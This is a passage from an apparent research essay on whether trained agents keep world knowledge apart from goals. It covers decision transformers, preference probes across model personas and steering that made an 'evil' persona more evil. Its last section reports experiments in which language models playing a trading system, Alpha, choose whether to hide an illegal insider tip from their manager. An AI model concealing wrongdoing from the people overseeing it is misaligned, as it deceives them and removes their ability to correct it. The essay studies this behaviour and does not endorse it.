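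A policy for one long-term goal is an intermediate case. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show that an observer with no prior knowledge of an environment with *N* states and *m* actions learns exactly *N* log₂ *m* bits about it from seeing an optimal policy for a single reward function. This holds for every reward function that does not give all states the same reward.

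For nine squares and four moves, this is 18 bits, just enough to record one move per square. The transition probabilities are real numbers, which no finite number of bits can specify exactly. So a policy that only fetches coffee reveals something about the floor, mainly how the moves compare with one another, but far too little to plan a route to the battery.

### Information without a separate component

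The theorem about general agents shows that the information is present in the policy as a whole, but that policy could still be a lookup table that lists the right first move for each either-or goal. Someone could work out from the table that the slippery move succeeds about 70% of the time, and use this figure in a planner. The table has no way to do this itself, so it would return nothing for an unlisted goal, even though its entries contained enough information to find the right move. *General agents contain world models* says that its proof does not establish that the agent uses the encoded model, for example to plan.

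An experiment could test whether the robot uses shared knowledge or stores separate responses for each command. Researchers would block a passage on its usual routes to both the coffee and the battery, then train it further only on commands to fetch coffee, until it learned to go around. They would then ask for the battery. The robot should avoid the blocked passage straight away if both routes draw on the same map, but walk into the obstacle if it stores its responses separately.

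The theorem also doesn't guarantee success on goals outside the class it covers. That class consists of things to achieve now, on the next step or eventually, in sequence or as alternatives. It excludes "Never enter the battery's corner", because the robot would have to comply forever. A policy that is excellent at every goal in the class might fail at this command, even though a planner with an accurate world model could handle it.

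The most serious limitation is that the theorem assumes competence across many goals, which is in doubt for the models in the earlier sections. It does not cover the Decision Transformers that could not join two familiar routes, or agents that largely ignore their commands. If the robot always moved up first, whatever the two conditions were, the method would put every transition probability close to zero because of the robot's habit, regardless of the floor. Researchers therefore need to establish that an agent pursues the goals it is given before they treat its choices as evidence of what it knows.

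Still, the theorem implies that any agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its environment works, regardless of how the agent was trained.

### The cost of keeping knowledge for every goal

Networks will probably often mix knowledge and goals anyway, because planning at every step takes a lot of computation, as Sobal and colleagues found. Training a policy does most of this computation in advance and stores the results as ready-made responses. This works well if users want only one task or a few similar ones, but poorly if they keep changing the objective.

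A system trained on one objective can also need less knowledge. Whether the floor in the battery's corner is slippery never affects the coffee robot's reward, so training doesn't teach the robot this fact. If a user later asks for the battery, the fact will be missing because the network never learned it, not because the command can't access it. A system that could switch to any goal would have to learn and retain facts that matter only for goals nobody may ever request. On this view, complete separation of knowledge from goals is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and most systems will lie somewhere in between.

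This argument has nothing to do with the orthogonality thesis, but it bears on whether a user can replace the goal of a trained system.

Another objection is that storing knowledge separately would not make it neutral between goals. If two agents have the same computing resources, but one wants to make metal goods and the other wants to find prime numbers, the first will learn more metallurgy and the second more number theory, even if both keep their world model apart from their goals. Swapping their goals would be technically easy but would produce two incompetent agents. This seems right to me for any learner with limited resources, so a modular design solves only part of the problem.

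Language models complicate the argument in the other direction, because their pretraining text comes from people with many different aims, and predicting it requires knowledge that is useful for all those aims. How hard it is to adapt a model to a new goal would then depend on how far that goal is from the training data. A model trained for friendly conversation would adapt easily to banter but poorly to a long strategic campaign, and the reverse would be true of a model trained on strategy games.

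The storage argument and the theorem are compatible. A network can get by with little world knowledge when it has few goals, as the 18-bit coffee policy illustrates, but not when it has to do well on many long ones. Storing ready-made responses also takes more memory as the number of goals grows. On the nine squares, even counting only goals that offer a choice between two one-step conditions, there are more than 10²¹, so no network could store a separate response to each. A network that did well on all of them would have to reuse knowledge in some form, though not necessarily in a separate component.

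### A Decision Transformer with one layer

Looking inside a network can show how it combines its command with what it observes. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph examined a very small model that received only the current return-to-go and a view of the squares around the agent. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal square while obstacles moved at random. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, depending on speed, and walking into a wall or an obstacle earned −1. Either one ended the episode.

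The training episodes came from an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent at different stages of its training. The resulting model learned three patterns of behaviour.

| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

The model could have earned −1 by walking into a wall, but it avoided walls whatever the request.

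To find which components produced these behaviours, Joseph replaced the output of one component at a time with its average. The model had two *attention heads*, units that each compute their own attention weights, followed by a small feed-forward network. Without one head, the model walked into obstacles even when the requested return was 0.9. Without the other, it entered the goal from above when the requested return was −1. Without the feed-forward network, it similarly entered the goal from the left.

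Unlike a planner, this model learned combinations of a return, an object in front of it and an action. Even "avoid the goal" was split across components responsible for different directions of approach.

The return can influence the action only through the attention heads, but the numbers representing the view already favoured some actions over others before the return could have any effect. In a rough calculation for the square directly ahead, Joseph found that a wall contributed −3.17 to the model's preference for moving forward over turning right, an empty square 0.27, an obstacle 0.14 and the goal 1.42. When the requested return is −1, the model therefore has to suppress a preference for moving towards the goal that is built into how it represents the view.

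This was partly an accident of the input format, which encoded an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, so the input value for an obstacle was three quarters of the value for a goal. Joseph presents the analysis as a proof of concept. A one-layer model with no memory is also poorly equipped to plan, and its task requires little planning. The example shows that a model can respond to its command quite sensibly without separating knowledge from goals, but larger models may be organised differently.

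### Preferences shared between characters

Large language models can play characters with opposite preferences, in line with the prediction orthogonality thesis. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether each character has its own internal way of evaluating options. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used these choices to calculate a score for how much each model favoured each task. They then fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal signals that predicts this score.

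The models made these choices in their default character, the helpful assistant. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

The team then applied the probe trained on the assistant, unchanged, to other characters. An evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have done about as badly at predicting the evil character's choices. But the probe's predictions correlated with those choices at +0.24. For all seven characters in the study, a probe trained on one predicted the preferences of each of the others better than the similarity of their tastes would explain.

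Changing the same signals also changed which task the model chose. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's signals for one task and subtracted it from the signals for the other. Across the range of strengths they report, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99% for the assistant, and from about 5% to 95% on average for six other characters. In open-ended conversation, the same intervention seemed to make the evil character more evil, but did not make the assistant evil.

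These signals seem to represent something like "good by the standards of the current character", with the prompt helping to set those standards. That is much closer to an exchangeable goal than anything in Joseph's small model, but a correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil character's preferences unexplained.

The sharing may depend on how the character is created. When further training, rather than a prompt, turned Qwen into a sadist, a probe trained on the assistant was essentially useless for predicting the sadist's preferences, and vice versa. In a small Llama model, probes did transfer between characters created by training. Changing Qwen's signals also did not control its choices the way it had with Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to use shared signals to represent several characters' preferences, while a larger one can keep them separate.

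The probe measures how a model evaluates options and provides much less evidence about where the model stores its knowledge of the world. But the probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, although nobody had trained it to do so. This could mean that the network partly mixes truth with value. It could equally mean that a helpful assistant prefers saying true things, an ordinary preference based on knowledge stored elsewhere.

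### A character's objective against the model's score

If a language model combined its prompted goal with its knowledge as a planner does, changing the facts should change how it pursues that goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran several relevant experiments on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after receiving an illegal tip. A manager, Amy, then asks whether Alpha had non-public information. Shkolnikov compared the probabilities the model gave to the concealing and truthful answers before the program picked either.

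In prompts where Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than in prompts where she did. The effect was much smaller for questions with negative wording, at 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

The payoff had a less sensible effect. In some versions of the prompt, Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns. This should make a planner more likely to conceal when concealment protects the gains and less likely when it forfeits them. In the positively worded questions, the objective increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, but also by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Perhaps the words "maximise quarterly returns" suggest a dishonest trader. But the models also did poorly on questions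 that checked whether they had registered the payoff rule, so they may have misunderstood the facts.

Shkolnikov then tested two objectives that could conflict, telling the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately. In one version, concealment protected Alpha's gains but lowered the model's score. The model's score shifted the preference by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while Alpha's gains shifted it by about 1 and 3 points. When the two objectives conflicted, the preference moved towards the model's score by about 5 and 8 points.

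The models blended the two objectives, whereas a system with a single slot for its goal might have been expected to switch to one or the other. Shkolnikov treats the result as exploratory, because the models registered Alpha's payoff less reliably and the two stakes were not comparable. The experiment also gives no evidence about goals that a model might have of its own, since the "model's" objective was just another sentence in the prompt.

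The last experiment tested whether the models could derive a strategy from a goal and the relevant facts. In the prompt, Shkolnikov told Alpha to preserve its gains and explained that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. A planner would conclude that it should not name the source. Yet when Shkolnikov added an explicit instruction to leave the source out, the preference for concealment rose by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Letting the models reason first did not close the gap, which was still about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen when Shkolnikov cut off the reasoning before it stated an answer. The models may have failed to connect the goal with the facts. But their developers also train them to avoid concealment, so they may have made the connection and held back until Shkolnikov explicitly told them to leave the source out.
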